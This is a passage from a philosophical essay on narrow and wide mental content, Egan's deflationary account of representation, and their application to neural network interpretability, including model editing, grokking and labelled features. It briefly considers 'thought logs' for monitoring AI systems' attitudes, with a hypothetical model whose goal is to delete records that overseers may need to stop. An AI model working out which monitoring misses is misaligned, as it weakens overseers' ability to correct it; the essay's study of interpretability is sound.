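But a formal description already groups the two copies together, so this argument doesn't show that we need narrow *content*. A better argument is that wide content can be too crude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Saul Kripke's example of Pierre, who grows up in France believing that "Londres" is pretty. He later moves to London, learns English by living there, and comes to believe that "London" is not pretty, without realising that the two names refer to the same city. In terms of wide content he contradicts himself,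 but he has made no error of reasoning. To explain what Pierre infers and does, we have to distinguish two states that are about the same city.

Language models may present similar cases. Chalmers (2025) notes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that models seem to handle "cheese" and "fromage" separately when researchers edit their stored facts. If an edited model called cheese expensive in English and cheap in French, wide content alone wouldn't explain the pattern. Robert Stalnaker accepts that we need finer distinctions in cases like Pierre's but denies that they must be narrow, since Pierre's two ways of thinking about London might depend on his social and causal history.

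Segal argues from concepts that refer to nothing. Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, which doesn't exist. The concept guided their reasoning and experiments even though there was no phlogiston to give it content, as water supposedly does for Oscar's concept. Segal suggests they would have reasoned the same way if phlogiston had existed. So whatever explains their reasoning was probably internal, and the same may be true when concepts do refer.

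The strongest consideration, I think most internalists would agree, concerns how content relates to computation.

Externalists have to explain what wide content adds to a formal description, since wide content can vary while the form stays fixed. Internalists don't face this problem in the same way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, they can say that the right pattern of formal operations determines narrow content, so a formal description already implies the content-involving one. That would let Peacocke explain why somebody makes a judgement with a certain content, while keeping to the internal facts that Stich's science allows.

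### Segal on shadows and cracks

Segal applied this approach to Marr in 1989. He says that state V has the same content in a woman and her duplicate, a broader category that he calls a "crackdow", whereas Burge says that it represents a shadow in one and a crack in the other. Neither woman's visual system distinguishes thin shadows from thin cracks. Nothing in the retinal image, the processing or the women's behaviour favours the more specific content, so a vision scientist has no good reason to attribute it.

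On this reading, V can still misrepresent the scene, as it does when a speck in the eye causes it and there is no crackdow on the surface. But when a crack causes V in the first woman, V is accurate. If she takes the crack for a shadow, the mistake is in her belief. Francescotti, who reads Marr's theory as neutral, would say that the theory requires neither Segal's interpretation nor Burge's.

It is hard to say how broad the category should be. A third duplicate might live in a world where strange optics make bright ridges the normal cause of V, and the category would have to include ridges to cover her too. If we keep adding worlds, we end up with something like "whatever produces a thin dark line on the retina", and even that would exclude a duplicate whose optic nerve is wired to a computer.

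The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that narrowness could be a matter of degree. Someone who sees an apple also sees its facing surface, and would still see that surface if the rest of the apple were missing. "Facing surface of an apple" is therefore a narrower content than "apple", but it isn't completely narrow, because a wax imitation has no such surface. The ratio of distance to height that an internalist might attribute to both depth networks is also only partly narrow. It is narrow relative to worlds that differ only in scale, but if the pictures came from a video game, there would be no car and no distance. Partial narrowness may be enough for many scientific purposes, but the definition requires exact duplicates to share narrow content wherever they are.

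### Aydede on symbols

Rescorla's externalist Turing machine had the odd consequence that two physically identical machines could be using different symbols. Murat Aydede's internalist version avoids this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suggests that we could classify symbols by their narrow content, so identical machines always use the same ones. Fodor's early view was similar in that a mental symbol WATER could denote H₂O in one person and XYZ in another but would express the same narrow content in both.

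Aydede (1998) argues in *Syntax, Content, and Functionalism* that a computational theory needs meaning to help sort symbols into types before it can get started, because the alternatives fail. He examines three things that Stich thought could make mental sentences in two people's brains the same. The first is physical shape, which Stich dismissed as hopeless. The second is meaning, which Stich wanted to avoid using. The third is causal role, that is, a sentence's potential interactions with stimuli, behaviour and other internal states. Stich's own theory relied on causal roles, but Aydede argues that they can't determine whether two people have the same mental sentence.

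His argument is also a problem for narrow content. Aydede (2005), in *Computation and Functionalism*, argues that a theory that derives narrow content from causal role has the same structure as Stich's. If all of a symbol's causal relations count, then almost nobody shares a symbol, since people differ in what they believe and infer. If only some count, we need a way to pick the ones that must match between people, and Aydede argues that the theory has none. So anyone who types symbols by narrow content needs a better account of where that content comes from.

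### How internal facts could fix content

One account identifies the narrow content of a concept with a description. Oscar and Twin Oscar might both think of water as the clear, odourless liquid that falls from the sky and fills the lakes around here. The words "around here" make this description pick out H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. But "liquid", "sky" and "lake" may have wide content themselves. We could replace them with further descriptions, but it isn't clear that we would ever reach a purely narrow vocabulary.

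Stephen White and Fodor proposed instead that narrow content is a function from environments to wide contents. For the depth network, let k be the length of the local metre in our metres. Then the narrow content of the output 10 is the function

N(k) = 10k.

In our world k = 1 and the output represents 10 metres; in the half-scale world k = 0.5 and it represents 5 metres. The function isn't true or false until k is specified. We can get a truth condition by evaluating the output in its own environment, so that it is accurate in a world of scale k if the surface is 10k metres away. But to work this out, we must already know how environments determine wide content. We also have to decide what counts as the same state in another world. Ned Block and Stalnaker point out that if we identify Oscar's mental sentence only by its form, there are possible minds in which that sentence means that dogs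 have fur.

On Chalmers's account, the narrow content of a thought is the set of ways the world might be that would make the thought true if they turned out to be actual. If we discovered that XYZ fills our lakes, we would conclude that water is XYZ, not that the lakes contain no water. So the thought that the lakes contain water is true in that scenario as well as in the familiar one. The account relies on what a thinker could work out by reasoning about a scenario, which makes it hard to apply to animals or to a network that only estimates depth.

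Conceptual role, which Block set out in 1986, is the account that fits networks most naturally. A state's conceptual role is the part it plays in reasoning and decision, between sensory input and behaviour. Suppose a person has a mental symbol \* and tends to believe P\*Q whenever they believe P and believe Q. Suppose they also tend to believe each of P and Q whenever they believe P\*Q. It seems reasonable to interpret \* as "and", and we can do so without looking outside the person's head.

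Words like "and" are the easiest case. A symbol for cats has no comparable set of rules, and people who disagree about cats will draw different inferences with it. Critics also object that rules of inference concern how people ought to reason, while causal roles concern how they do reason. Others think "and" has its role because of what it means, not the other way around.

Experiments on editing language models show why it matters which parts of a state's conceptual role determine its content. Chalmers describes work by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who altered a middle layer of the language model GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. Intuitively, the model still represents the Eiffel Tower but gets its location wrong. But if a state's whole conceptual role determines what it represents, then the edit changed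 the content too, and it is no longer clear that the model is wrong about the same tower.

Block himself asked whether conceptual role is really content. It doesn't directly supply truth conditions, and he allowed that it may only help determine content.

### Meaning without reference in language models

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022) that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning, because meaning in humans comes largely from conceptual role, or how concepts relate to each other. They concluded that determining whether a model grasps meanings requires examining how its internal states relate to each other, and that its architecture, training data and objective of predicting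 the next word can't settle the question. If they are right, interpretability research is directly relevant to whether models grasp meanings.

Bender and Koller's side can answer that relations among words, however intricate, don't connect any of them to things. Piantadosi and Hill accept that reference may be missing but deny that meaning requires it. In 2023, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued from externalist premises that a language model's words may refer, because the model gets them from a community of speakers who already use them to refer. They are more willing than Piantadosi and Hill to say that a model's words refer, but their argument makes meaning depend on the model's history.

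Chalmers takes a position between these. He reports a widespread view that neither the information a state carries nor the way a system uses it is enough for a complete theory of content. Information works better for perception and use works better for abstract concepts such as democracy, though use often leaves the content indeterminate. This suggests that conceptual role may account for much of what a language model does with "therefore" or "democracy" without determining what it represents by "cat".

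### Narrow content as a practical choice

Chalmers wants interpretability researchers to identify a system's *propositional attitudes*, states such as believing that it is raining or wanting to win a game. Finding which concepts are active isn't enough, because the concepts of killing and of humans could be active both in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans". Knowing the proposition isn't enough either, since a system might represent an earthquake because it believes one has happened or because it wants one to happen. His long-term goal is a *thought log*, a running list of a system's most important attitudes.

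Externalism is an obstacle to this because it makes a complete log depend on facts outside the system. Chalmers offers several ways around it. Researchers could include the environment among the facts they interpret, although they may not know all the relevant facts or how to specify them in advance. They could restrict themselves to narrow content, which may be enough for many interpretability purposes. He thinks every mental state has narrow content alongside any wide content. Or they could use environmental facts where they have them and relatively narrow descriptions elsewhere, writing "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water". He thinks such a description loses little explanatory power.

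This is plausible for the distinctions that matter most to Chalmers. Whether a system wants an earthquake or expects one doesn't depend on the chemical makeup of the water around it. But narrow content leaves out which things in the world the attitudes are about. For example, two copies of a model that manages computer files might be running, one in a test environment and one in a hospital, with identical inputs so far. Both logs might read "Goal: delete the old records on this machine." The narrow content is the same, but somebody deciding whether to intervene needs to know which machine it is.

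Chalmers's compromise also depends on descriptions in ordinary English, so the worry about "liquid" and "lake" applies to it too. This may not matter much in practice, because the people reading the log share an environment with the people who wrote its vocabulary. It matters more for the philosophical claim that the internal facts alone determine what the log should contain.

### Newman's problem

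Bertrand Russell argued that science tells us only about the structure of the physical world. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that science would then tell us almost nothing. His objection applies to any theory on which the relations among internal states determine what those states represent.

Take a network with three hidden states, a, b and c. Suppose that a tends to bring about b, and b tends to bring about c. Treating a relation as a set of ordered pairs, we can write

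R = {(a, b), (b, c)}.

Now choose any three objects, say the Eiffel Tower, a teaspoon and Mars. Let a stand for the tower, b for the teaspoon and c for Mars, and define a new relation among them:

S = {(tower, teaspoon), (teaspoon, Mars)}.

S holds between two of the objects exactly when R holds between the states that stand for them. The match is perfect, but three other objects would have matched the states just as well. The original three can also be assigned to the states in six different ways, each with its own version of S.

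The same argument applies to a bigger network. With a million states we need a million objects, and we can copy every relation across. If the relations have strengths, such as how much one state raises the activation of another, we can assign the same strengths to the corresponding pairs of objects. So if we know only that some objects stand in some relations with the right pattern, we know little more than that there are enough objects.

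The conceptual roles themselves are still definite, since a does bring about b, but the argument shows that such facts don't determine what a, b and c are *about*. Egan similarly says that an interpretation of a computational system is a structure-preserving mapping and is therefore not unique. The states of a visual system might, in principle, also match plausible moves in a chess game.

### Restricting the relations and anchoring the states

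We defined the relation S only to get the match. It has no name and appears in no law of nature. David Lewis argued in reply to similar puzzles that some properties and relations are more natural than others, and that interpretations should favour the natural ones. If we require S to be a natural relation, we rule out the tower, the teaspoon and Mars.

Many other candidates remain. A grandmother, a mother and a daughter fit the pattern if S is "is the mother of", and a spark, a fire and smoke fit it if S is "directly causes". A larger network with a more intricate structure would have fewer natural matches, perhaps only one kind. But the half-scale world has the same pattern of natural relations as ours, so even a very rich structure wouldn't determine whether the depth network represents our distances or the half-scale ones.

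The content may also not stay narrow. If a state represents whichever nearby things best fit the pattern, then Oscar's state represents H₂O and his twin's represents XYZ. To keep the content narrow, an internalist has to equate it with the general condition that *something* fits the pattern. Duplicates would share that content, but it specifies very little about the world.

Another reply is to anchor some of the states by their inputs. Suppose a becomes active only when a bright patch appears beside a dark one, so we take it to represent an edge. One anchor isn't enough, because S could still relate the edge to a teaspoon and the teaspoon to Mars. But suppose we also anchor c to a particular sound and require S to be direct causation. Then b must represent something that the edge causes and that causes the sound. Together, anchors and natural relations can narrow the candidates a great deal.

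Egan herself anchors content by requiring that a system's states, identified independently of the interpretation, at least covary with the things they represent. This requirement rules out interpreting a wall as an adding machine, because whoever assigned numbers to the wall would have to do the adding. But covariation with things in the world depends on the world, so content anchored in this way is wide.

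To keep content narrow, an internalist has to tie states to proximal inputs. If a represents a pattern of pixel values, then duplicates share its content, provided we count the input layer as part of the system. Later states will then represent either pixels or things described in terms of pixels, such as "whatever around here usually produces this pattern". That description applies to our cars in our world and to half-size cars in the other.

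A language model's proximal inputs are tokens, and each token reaches the network as a number that identifies an entry in a vocabulary list. An internalist can anchor a hidden state to entry 4,000, say, but this doesn't connect the state to water, even if the entry is the word "water". The connection is much clearer if the anchor is the English word with the meaning that English speakers give it. But that meaning depends on a community of speakers, as in Burge's arthritis example, and on what the liquid in their environment is. So anchoring hidden states to words with their public meanings would do most to solve Newman's problem for language models, but it would also make the states' content wide.

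### Empty or too coarse

Externalists complain that accounts of narrow content fail in one of two ways. Some seem to leave no content at all. Stich's *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax* opens with Fodor's admission that his is "in a certain sense, a 'no content' account of narrow content". Fodor treats narrow content as a function from environments to wide contents, which can't be put into English because English sentences have wide content. Others seem to add nothing useful, because if narrow content always varies with form, a psychologist who already has the formal description seems to gain nothing from it.

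Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne made a related criticism in 2018. They think that useful content should at least determine whether a thought is true in the circumstances in which it occurs. In one of their examples, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two duplicates sit in identical offices and each thinks "I am in room 250", but only one is right. If their thoughts share a narrow content, that content can be true only relative to a thinker. In other cases it must also be relative to a time, and Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne argue that narrow content would eventually need too many such additions to be useful as content. An internalist can reasonably accept the first few, since two copies of a language model on different servers can also both produce "this server is in Dublin" when only one of the servers is there.

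Other accounts provide content that is too coarse. The ratio of distance to height, for example, can't explain why the delivery robot stops safely in one world and hits the wall in the other. An internalist will reply that it doesn't need to, because the robot's estimate is the same in both worlds and the different results come from the streets. But perceptual psychologists also want to explain why a system's estimates are accurate where it normally operates, and that requires content that can be accurate there and inaccurate elsewhere.

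Narrow content would be more useful if it had the generality Peacocke claims for content-involving explanations and could group together networks that encode distance differently. Aydede's objection is strongest here, because two networks trained from different random weights will differ in many details of how their states interact. Unless internalists can say which details matter, they can guarantee the same narrow content only for exact copies, which the formal description already groups together.

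Egan thinks computational psychology doesn't need to search for narrow content. In her view, it would need narrow content only if computational states had their content essentially, and she denies that they do.

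## The deflationary view: content is a gloss on a mathematical function

Egan can deny this because she thinks computational theories already have a mathematical way to distinguish states. A mechanism that adds is an adder whatever the numbers stand for. Her book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) applies this idea to cognitive science and to ordinary talk about belief and experience. *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* (Orlandi, 2026) describes her position as an alternative to both realism and fictionalism.

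The position combines three claims, which Egan sets out in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*. Calling a state a representation doesn't presuppose a special relation between the state and what it is about. States don't have their contents essentially. And people always attribute content to a state for some purpose. Egan still regards vehicles as real parts or processes of the brain.

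### What the theory contains

In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan explains the mathematical part with an adding machine and two mappings. A *realization function* groups the machine's physical states into types that matter to how it works. An *interpretation function* assigns a number to each type. If the states assigned 2 and 3 cause the machine to enter the state assigned 5, and the same holds for other pairs and their sums, then the machine computes addition. Its states represent numbers, which Egan calls their *mathematical content*.

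Marr's filter works on the same principle with a harder function. It blurs the image and then takes the Laplacian, which measures how quickly the rate of change in intensity is itself changing. In one dimension, and leaving out the blurring, we can approximate the Laplacian at a point by adding the two neighbouring values and subtracting twice the value at the point. Suppose a row of six pixels has the intensities

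10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50.

The results at the four inner pixels are 0, 40, −40 and 0. The sign changes where the dark part of the row meets the bright part, so the zero-crossing is there.

The arithmetic would be the same if the six numbers were air pressures at successive moments. Egan's *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content* makes this point with an example from Martin Davies. One creature's visual system has a component, the "visex", that is physically identical to a component of another creature's auditory system, the "audex". If a surgeon swapped them, neither creature would behave differently. Egan concludes that the two components are computationally the same, although one contributes to sight and the other to hearing.

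The *theory proper*, as she calls it, specifies the function, the algorithm that computes it, the structures the algorithm uses and the processes that operate on them. A complete account would also explain how neurons implement these. None of this yet explains how the creature sees, because computing a Laplacian would be useless in many environments. So the theory proper also has an *ecological component*, which consists of general facts about the creature's normal surroundings. Examples are Marr's assumption about filters that agree and Ullman's assumption that most things are rigid.

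In Egan's view, these ingredients are enough to explain the creature's success without attributing distal content to anything. Talk of representing edges belongs to an *intentional gloss* on the theory. Marr could have given the structure he called EDGE an arbitrary name, such as Egan's "INTERNAL STRUCTURE #17". The name EDGE reminds readers what the structure contributes to seeing, and the claim that it represents edges is shorthand for facts about what it normally covaries with.

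The gloss has several uses. Vision scientists start by asking how an animal sees what is around it, and the gloss shows that the mathematical function answers that question. It also helps them keep track of a long process, and it can stand in for an unfinished theory. Finally, it lets them classify the mechanism's runs as accurate or mistaken. An Ames room, for example, has distorted proportions but is built to look normal from one viewpoint. The visual system computes the same function there as always, but people misjudge the space, which is a mistake relative to the task of seeing what is where.

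Theorists can gloss one state in more than one way. When a frog snaps at a fly, they might say that its visual state represents a fly, food, or a small dark moving thing. Egan thinks the choice depends on whether they want to explain the frog's place in its ecosystem, its nutrition, or the workings of its visual system. But she still requires the state to covary with what it is said to represent. Egan says we would need evidence that a system's states track the market to interpret them as representing the Dow Jones index. The system must also use the states in a way that helps with the task.

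Noam Chomsky would drop distal content altogether. He regards "represents an edge" as loose talk that helps to sort structures by their role in processing. Egan replies in *How to Think about Mental Content* that Chomsky is right about the theory proper but misses the purpose of the gloss, which is to show how the mathematics in a theory of vision relates to vision.

### Visua and Twin Visua

Egan tests the view on a variant of Segal's case of shadows and cracks. Visua is a mechanism that computes depth from retinal disparity, like the device in her reply to Peacocke. On Earth, its states covary with the edges of objects, and the theorist who discovered how it works describes them as representing edges. Twin Visua is a physical duplicate on a planet where light behaves differently and its states covary with shadows. Tracking shadows helps the local creatures see their surroundings.

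An editor asks the theorist for a version of her textbook that will sell on both planets. The mathematics, the algorithm and the neural wiring can stay the same. But "edge" is wrong for one planet and "shadow" is wrong for the other, so the theorist invents a broader property, *edgedow*, that covers both. The new book sells badly on Earth because readers have to learn an odd vocabulary and then consult an appendix to find out how edgedows relate to the edges they wanted to know about. The editor gives up and commissions a separate gloss for each planet, with the same account of the mechanism in both books.

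Edgedow resembles Segal's crackdow, but Egan points out that it isn't narrow content, because a duplicate on a third planet might not track edgedows either. A gloss that worked on every possible planet would hardly resemble ordinary content. She also thinks edgedow is as scientifically respectable as edge, but less useful to readers who live among edges.

Burge would say that Visua and Twin Visua are in different representational states, and Segal would say that their states share one content. On Egan's view, they are in the same computational state, and what that state represents depends on what we are trying to explain.

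Egan can hold that computational theories are individualistic while the contents they attribute are usually wide, because she doesn't think that states have their contents essentially. *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content* argues for individualism on the grounds that a realization function groups states by their physical features. Any grouping that fits Visua also fits its physical duplicate, Twin Visua, so a theorist has no computational grounds for describing them differently. Content is usually wide because theories of perception have to explain how creatures find out about their surroundings. A gloss in terms of edges would help show this, whereas one in terms of retinal patterns wouldn't, and whether a state covaries with edges depends on where the creature lives. Someone who thought that states had their contents essentially would have to give up either individualism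 or wide content.

Only part of the theory proper is individualistic, however. The ecological component describes the environment, so it has to differ between the two planets. Visua and Twin Visua share the function, the algorithm and everything else inside them.

The same treatment works for the depth network and its copy in the half-scale world. Both compute the same function from pixels to numbers, and each team of engineers can gloss the output in its own metres. Even if our engineers run their network in the half-scale world for ten years, Egan doesn't need a theory of which environment is normal. An engineer who wants to know why the delivery robot keeps hitting walls will say that the network overestimates distances. Someone who has recalibrated the brakes to suit the outputs may prefer to say that it measures in half-metres.

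Mohan Matthen objects that content explains more than the deflationary view allows. In Matthen's *Representationalism Defended*, people see an object whose image has a mathematical property C that spheres normally produce. They cup their hands to pick it up, and if it is on a slope they expect it to roll. They have learned that *spheres* roll, so we can explain their expectation only by saying that they took the object for a sphere. The correlation between C and spheres explains why acting this way usually succeeds, but not why they act this way. Egan (2014) answers that contents do serve important explanatory purposes, but that we might assign the same mechanism different contents in another environment. This is a good reason to deny that content individuates the mechanism, but it less clearly answers Matthen, whose point is about what explains a perceiver's expectations in her actual environment.

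### Five metres and five hundred centimetres

Egan says that computational states have their mathematical contents essentially. A critic can object that the numbers depend on our choice of units. In the example of size estimation, a distance of 5 metres and an angle of 2 degrees gave a width of about 0.17 metres. In centimetres, the inputs are 500 and 2 and the output is about 17. The numbers are different, but the viewer's estimates are the same, because 5 metres and 500 centimetres are the same distance. Vision scientists don't ask whether the brain uses metres, which suggests that they identify the estimate by the distance and use the number only to specify it.

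In this example we can keep the formula when we change from metres to centimetres, because multiplying the distance by 100 multiplies the width by 100. Other functions change with the units. The delivery robot brakes when its distance estimate falls to 2 in metres, or 200 in centimetres, so the two descriptions give different functions on numbers.

The problem is worse for hidden states, because nobody chose their units. The engineers chose the units of the network's output when they wrote the training labels in metres, but they made no such choice for a hidden node. In a common type of network, a node passes on its total if it is positive and passes on zero otherwise. An engineer could multiply such a node's incoming weights and bias by 100 and divide its outgoing weights by 100. An activation of 5 would become 500, but the network's outputs would stay the same.

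Egan sees little point in asking whether a mechanism's states *really* represent specific vectors. She holds that a mathematical description is justified if it captures the causal organisation behind the capacity. The descriptions in metres and centimetres capture it equally well, so she could say that what is essential is what they share, such as the fact that one state stands for twice as much as another. That would answer most of the objection. It would also mean that the theory no longer assigns 5 to a state, as it seemed to with the adding machine, but only a place in a pattern of ratios.

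### Does content settle which function a system computes?

Shagrir raises a related worry in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*. He agrees that computational theories refer to vehicles and mathematical contents and don't mention edges or distances. But he argues that distal content helps determine which mathematical function a system computes, because some physical devices, including a simple logic gate, fit more than one logical description equally well. Something outside the device makes one description explain the behaviour of the whole system, and he thinks the best candidate is what the device's states represent. If that content is a gloss, then the choice of function is partly a gloss too, and computation is less real than Egan wants.

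According to Shagrir, Egan's general answer is that deviant interpretations explain nothing, because the role of mathematical content is to characterise the causal organisation behind a capacity. Shagrir replies that in his cases the causal organisation is the same and each description is explanatory in a different setting. Egan could respond by giving up interpretation functions and describing only the vehicles, but then mathematical content would be as much a gloss as content about edges is, and she has said that mathematical content is essential.

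Egan allows that even mathematical content has a pragmatic rationale, because scientists prefer to describe mechanisms with functions they already understand. This makes the contrast between theory and gloss less sharp than it first appears. Mathematical and distal content both depend on what theorists find useful, and the remaining difference is that only the mathematical description applies in every environment.

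### Cells that respond to faces

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, uses scientific practice to argue against Egan. Egan holds that content belongs in the theory proper only if it is essential to the states and determined by a naturalistic relation, meaning one that doesn't depend on what theorists find convenient. Heemskerk accepts these standards but argues that content meets both in Le Chang and Doris Tsao's 2017 study of face recognition.

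Chang and Tsao wanted to know how the primate brain encodes faces. They took 200 faces from an online database, marked landmarks on each by hand, and extracted the 25 dimensions along which the landmarks' positions varied most. One of these combined the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes. They extracted another 25 dimensions for appearance, including the texture and hue of the skin. Any face then corresponded to a list of 50 numbers, and software could generate new faces by choosing the numbers at random. The researchers showed these faces to macaques and recorded the firing of single cells in two parts of the brain, ML/MF and AM.

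They found that a cell's response depended on the dot product of the face's 50 numbers with the cell's own 50 numbers, which they called its axis. This is the same operation as projecting a hidden state onto a direction. On average, a cell was sensitive to about six of the 50 dimensions. Cells in ML/MF responded mostly to shape and cells in AM mostly to appearance, though each area contained some of both. The researchers could use the firing of about 200 cells to reconstruct with high accuracy the face a monkey had been looking at.

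Heemskerk argues that the two types of cell compute the same function, the dot product, and that Chang and Tsao distinguish them by what they encode. If so, the two types are individuated by their content rather than by the mathematical function they compute.

But it isn't obvious that the function is the same. If we simplify a face to two numbers, 2 for shape and −1 for appearance, a cell with the axis (1, 0) gives 2 and a cell with the axis (0, 1) gives −1. The cells give different values for the same input, so in the ordinary mathematical sense they compute different functions, even though both functions are dot products. Heemskerk anticipates this reply and says that no mathematical principle determines the numbers in a cell's axis, which would be arbitrary if we didn't know which features of a face they correspond to. That is true, but Egan doesn't need mathematics to explain why a cell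 has its particular axis. She needs the axes to differ, and she can put the correspondence with features of faces into the ecological component.

Heemskerk also offers a thought experiment in which the ML/MF cells come to encode sound instead of shape. Either the animal can no longer recognise faces, or it recognises them by a different strategy, so the change in content has changed the system. But Heemskerk himself says that the cells' mathematical function would have to change as well. To show that content matters beyond the function, he would need a case where the content changes while the function stays fixed. Visua and Twin Visua are such a case, and the change in content makes no difference to their mechanism.

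Heemskerk's argument that content is naturalistic is more persuasive. A neuron might fire 50 times a second for green and 100 for blue, but connect to neurons that can't register any rate above 50. An experimenter with an electrode could then read the colour from the first neuron, but the rest of the brain couldn't. He proposes that a state's content should include only what earlier stages can detect and later stages can decode. This is a fact about the system and doesn't depend on the experimenter's interests. The restriction rules out many things that merely covary with a state, much as intervening on a network rules out information that a probe can read but the network never uses.

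He grants that Chang and Tsao's hypothesis about what the monkey's brain decodes needs further testing, and that calling these cells representations of *faces* is only a gloss, since the study defines shape and appearance precisely but leaves "face" as an everyday word. Even for shape, his two constraints leave a choice open. Because the monkeys were looking at pictures, the cells' responses covaried with both the arrangement of landmarks in an image and the shape of the face it depicted. Later stages that decoded one would also decode the other. Heemskerk could accept this much indeterminacy as harmless, but Egan thinks theorists choose between a proximal content (here, the image) and a distal one (the face) for their own purposes.

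### A network that adds on a circle

Egan's account applies most clearly to a network whose mathematics researchers know. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Neel Nanda and colleagues, 2023) explains how a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, performs modular addition. Given two numbers from 0 to 112, the network had to return the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. It first memorised the pairs it had trained on, and much later in training it began to give correct answers for pairs it had never seen.

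By then, it had learned to turn each number into the cosine and sine of an angle, which amounts to placing the numbers around a circle. A smaller circle shows how this helps. Take 12 numbers, 30 degrees apart, so that adding works as it does on a clock face, and write w for 30 degrees. To combine a and b, the network uses the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

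Let a be 9 and b be 5. The angle for 9 is 270 degrees, with cosine 0 and sine −1. The angle for 5 is 150 degrees, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5. The identities give 0.5 and 0.87, which are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, the angle for 2. This is the correct answer, because 9 + 5 is 14, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12.

The network then scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. Here the correct answer, 2, scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 are close behind with 0.87. To separate them, the network uses several circles at once. If a second circle places successive numbers 150 degrees apart and we add the two scores, 2 gets a total of 2 and the best of the others get 1. Nanda and colleagues supported their account with interventions. The network's performance collapsed when they removed the few frequencies it relied on, but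 not when they removed the others.

Later work revised the account of the algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that some networks trained on this task average the two points on the circle instead of multiplying cosines and sines. The average of the points for 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 210 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60, so the answer is again 2. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argued that both methods are versions of one more abstract algorithm. In Egan's terms, these researchers agree about the function and have been revising the next part of the theory proper, the algorithm.

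This explanation doesn't require the network to represent anything beyond the mathematics. The clock face is a gloss that helps us follow the identities. If somebody installed the network in a scheduling program, we could say that it represents hours. But the training data had nothing to do with time, and even if it had, that wouldn't improve the explanation of why the network gets 2 from 9 and 5.

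The activations alone do not settle even the mathematical content. We can rename each number n on the 12-number circle as the remainder when 2ⁿ is divided by 13, so that 9 becomes 5, 5 becomes 6, and 2 becomes 4. The network's result that 9 and 5 give 2 then becomes the result that 5 and 6 give 4, which is correct if the network is *multiplying*, because 30 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 13. The renaming works for every pair. So the same activations carry out addition under one interpretation and multiplication under another, and the reason to favour addition is that the experimenters numbered the tokens that way. This supports Shagrir's view, since a fact outside the network helps to settle which function it computes. But that fact is a convention about labels, and Egan can accept a dependence on it more easily than a dependence on edges or distances.

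Early in training, a network that has only memorised its examples gives wrong sums for most other pairs. We can call it a bad adder or say that it perfectly computes some other, very untidy function. Egan allows for mathematical misrepresentation when a device malfunctions, but this network isn't malfunctioning. We call its answers wrong because we know what the experimenters were training it to do.

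### When the label names a thing in the world

In 2024 Anthropic reported a feature in its model Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge and on pictures of it. Researchers label many such features, often found with sparse autoencoders, which split a hidden state into a large number of simpler components. Unlike anything in the adding network, the bridge label names an object in San Francisco.

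If the label is a gloss, researchers may choose it to suit their purpose. Someone studying how the model answers questions about tourism can call a feature a Golden Gate Bridge feature. Someone studying how the model predicts its next token might prefer "text that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge", and the two needn't argue about which is correct. Researchers may also call it a mistake when the feature responds to a different red bridge, if they specify the task they are judging it by. They may use the label before they understand the mechanism.

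That last permission matters because the theory proper is mostly missing in such cases. Egan's examples all involve functions that mathematicians already understood, such as the Laplacian or vector subtraction. For the bridge feature, researchers have every weight and can repeat every step of the arithmetic, but nobody has found a compact function that it computes, comparable to modular addition in the small transformer. The label is a placeholder for a theory, and there may be no tidy theory to replace it.

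Caitlin Mace and Adina Roskies argue that content has a bigger role than Egan admits, because neuroscientists find vehicles by looking for signals that correlate with a supposed content, so content can't be something added only afterward. Egan agrees, in her *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, that the search needs an experimental variable such as a feature of the stimulus. Interpretability researchers often search this way too. Sofroniew and colleagues, for example, found their emotion directions by sorting stories according to the emotion they depicted. But *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content* already distinguishes between using an interpretation to pick out a state and using it to say what the state is. This distinction is easy to maintain in a network, because once researchers have found a direction, they can specify it as a list of numbers without mentioning how they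 found it.

On this view, a label needs evidence that the feature covaries with the bridge, or at least with text about it, and that the model uses the feature in a way that bears on the task. Researchers can't cite the label as a cause of the model's behaviour in addition to what activates the feature and how the feature affects later layers. They can't conclude that two networks work in the same way because both have a feature with the same label, just as they couldn't infer from two correct answers that both networks multiply cosines. Nor can they infer from the label alone how the feature will behave on inputs unlike those they have tested. The label summarises correlations in the environments they studied, so they have to check those correlations again in a new one.

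## Would the same network compute the same thing elsewhere?

Since engineers can run copies of one network in different environments, they can build cases that philosophers had to imagine. A single hidden unit with two inputs is enough to show the disagreement:

h = max(0, x₁ − x₂).

The unit subtracts the second input from the first and returns zero if the result is negative. With inputs of 0.9 and 0.3, its activation is 0.6. If we swap the inputs, its activation is 0.

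Suppose one copy of the unit gets its inputs from two neighbouring pixels of a camera, where 0 is black and 1 is white. An activation of 0.6 goes with a bright patch to the left of a dark one, as at the edge of an object. A second copy gets its inputs from two microphones, one on each side of a robot's head. In this copy, an activation of 0.6 goes with a sound that is louder on the left.

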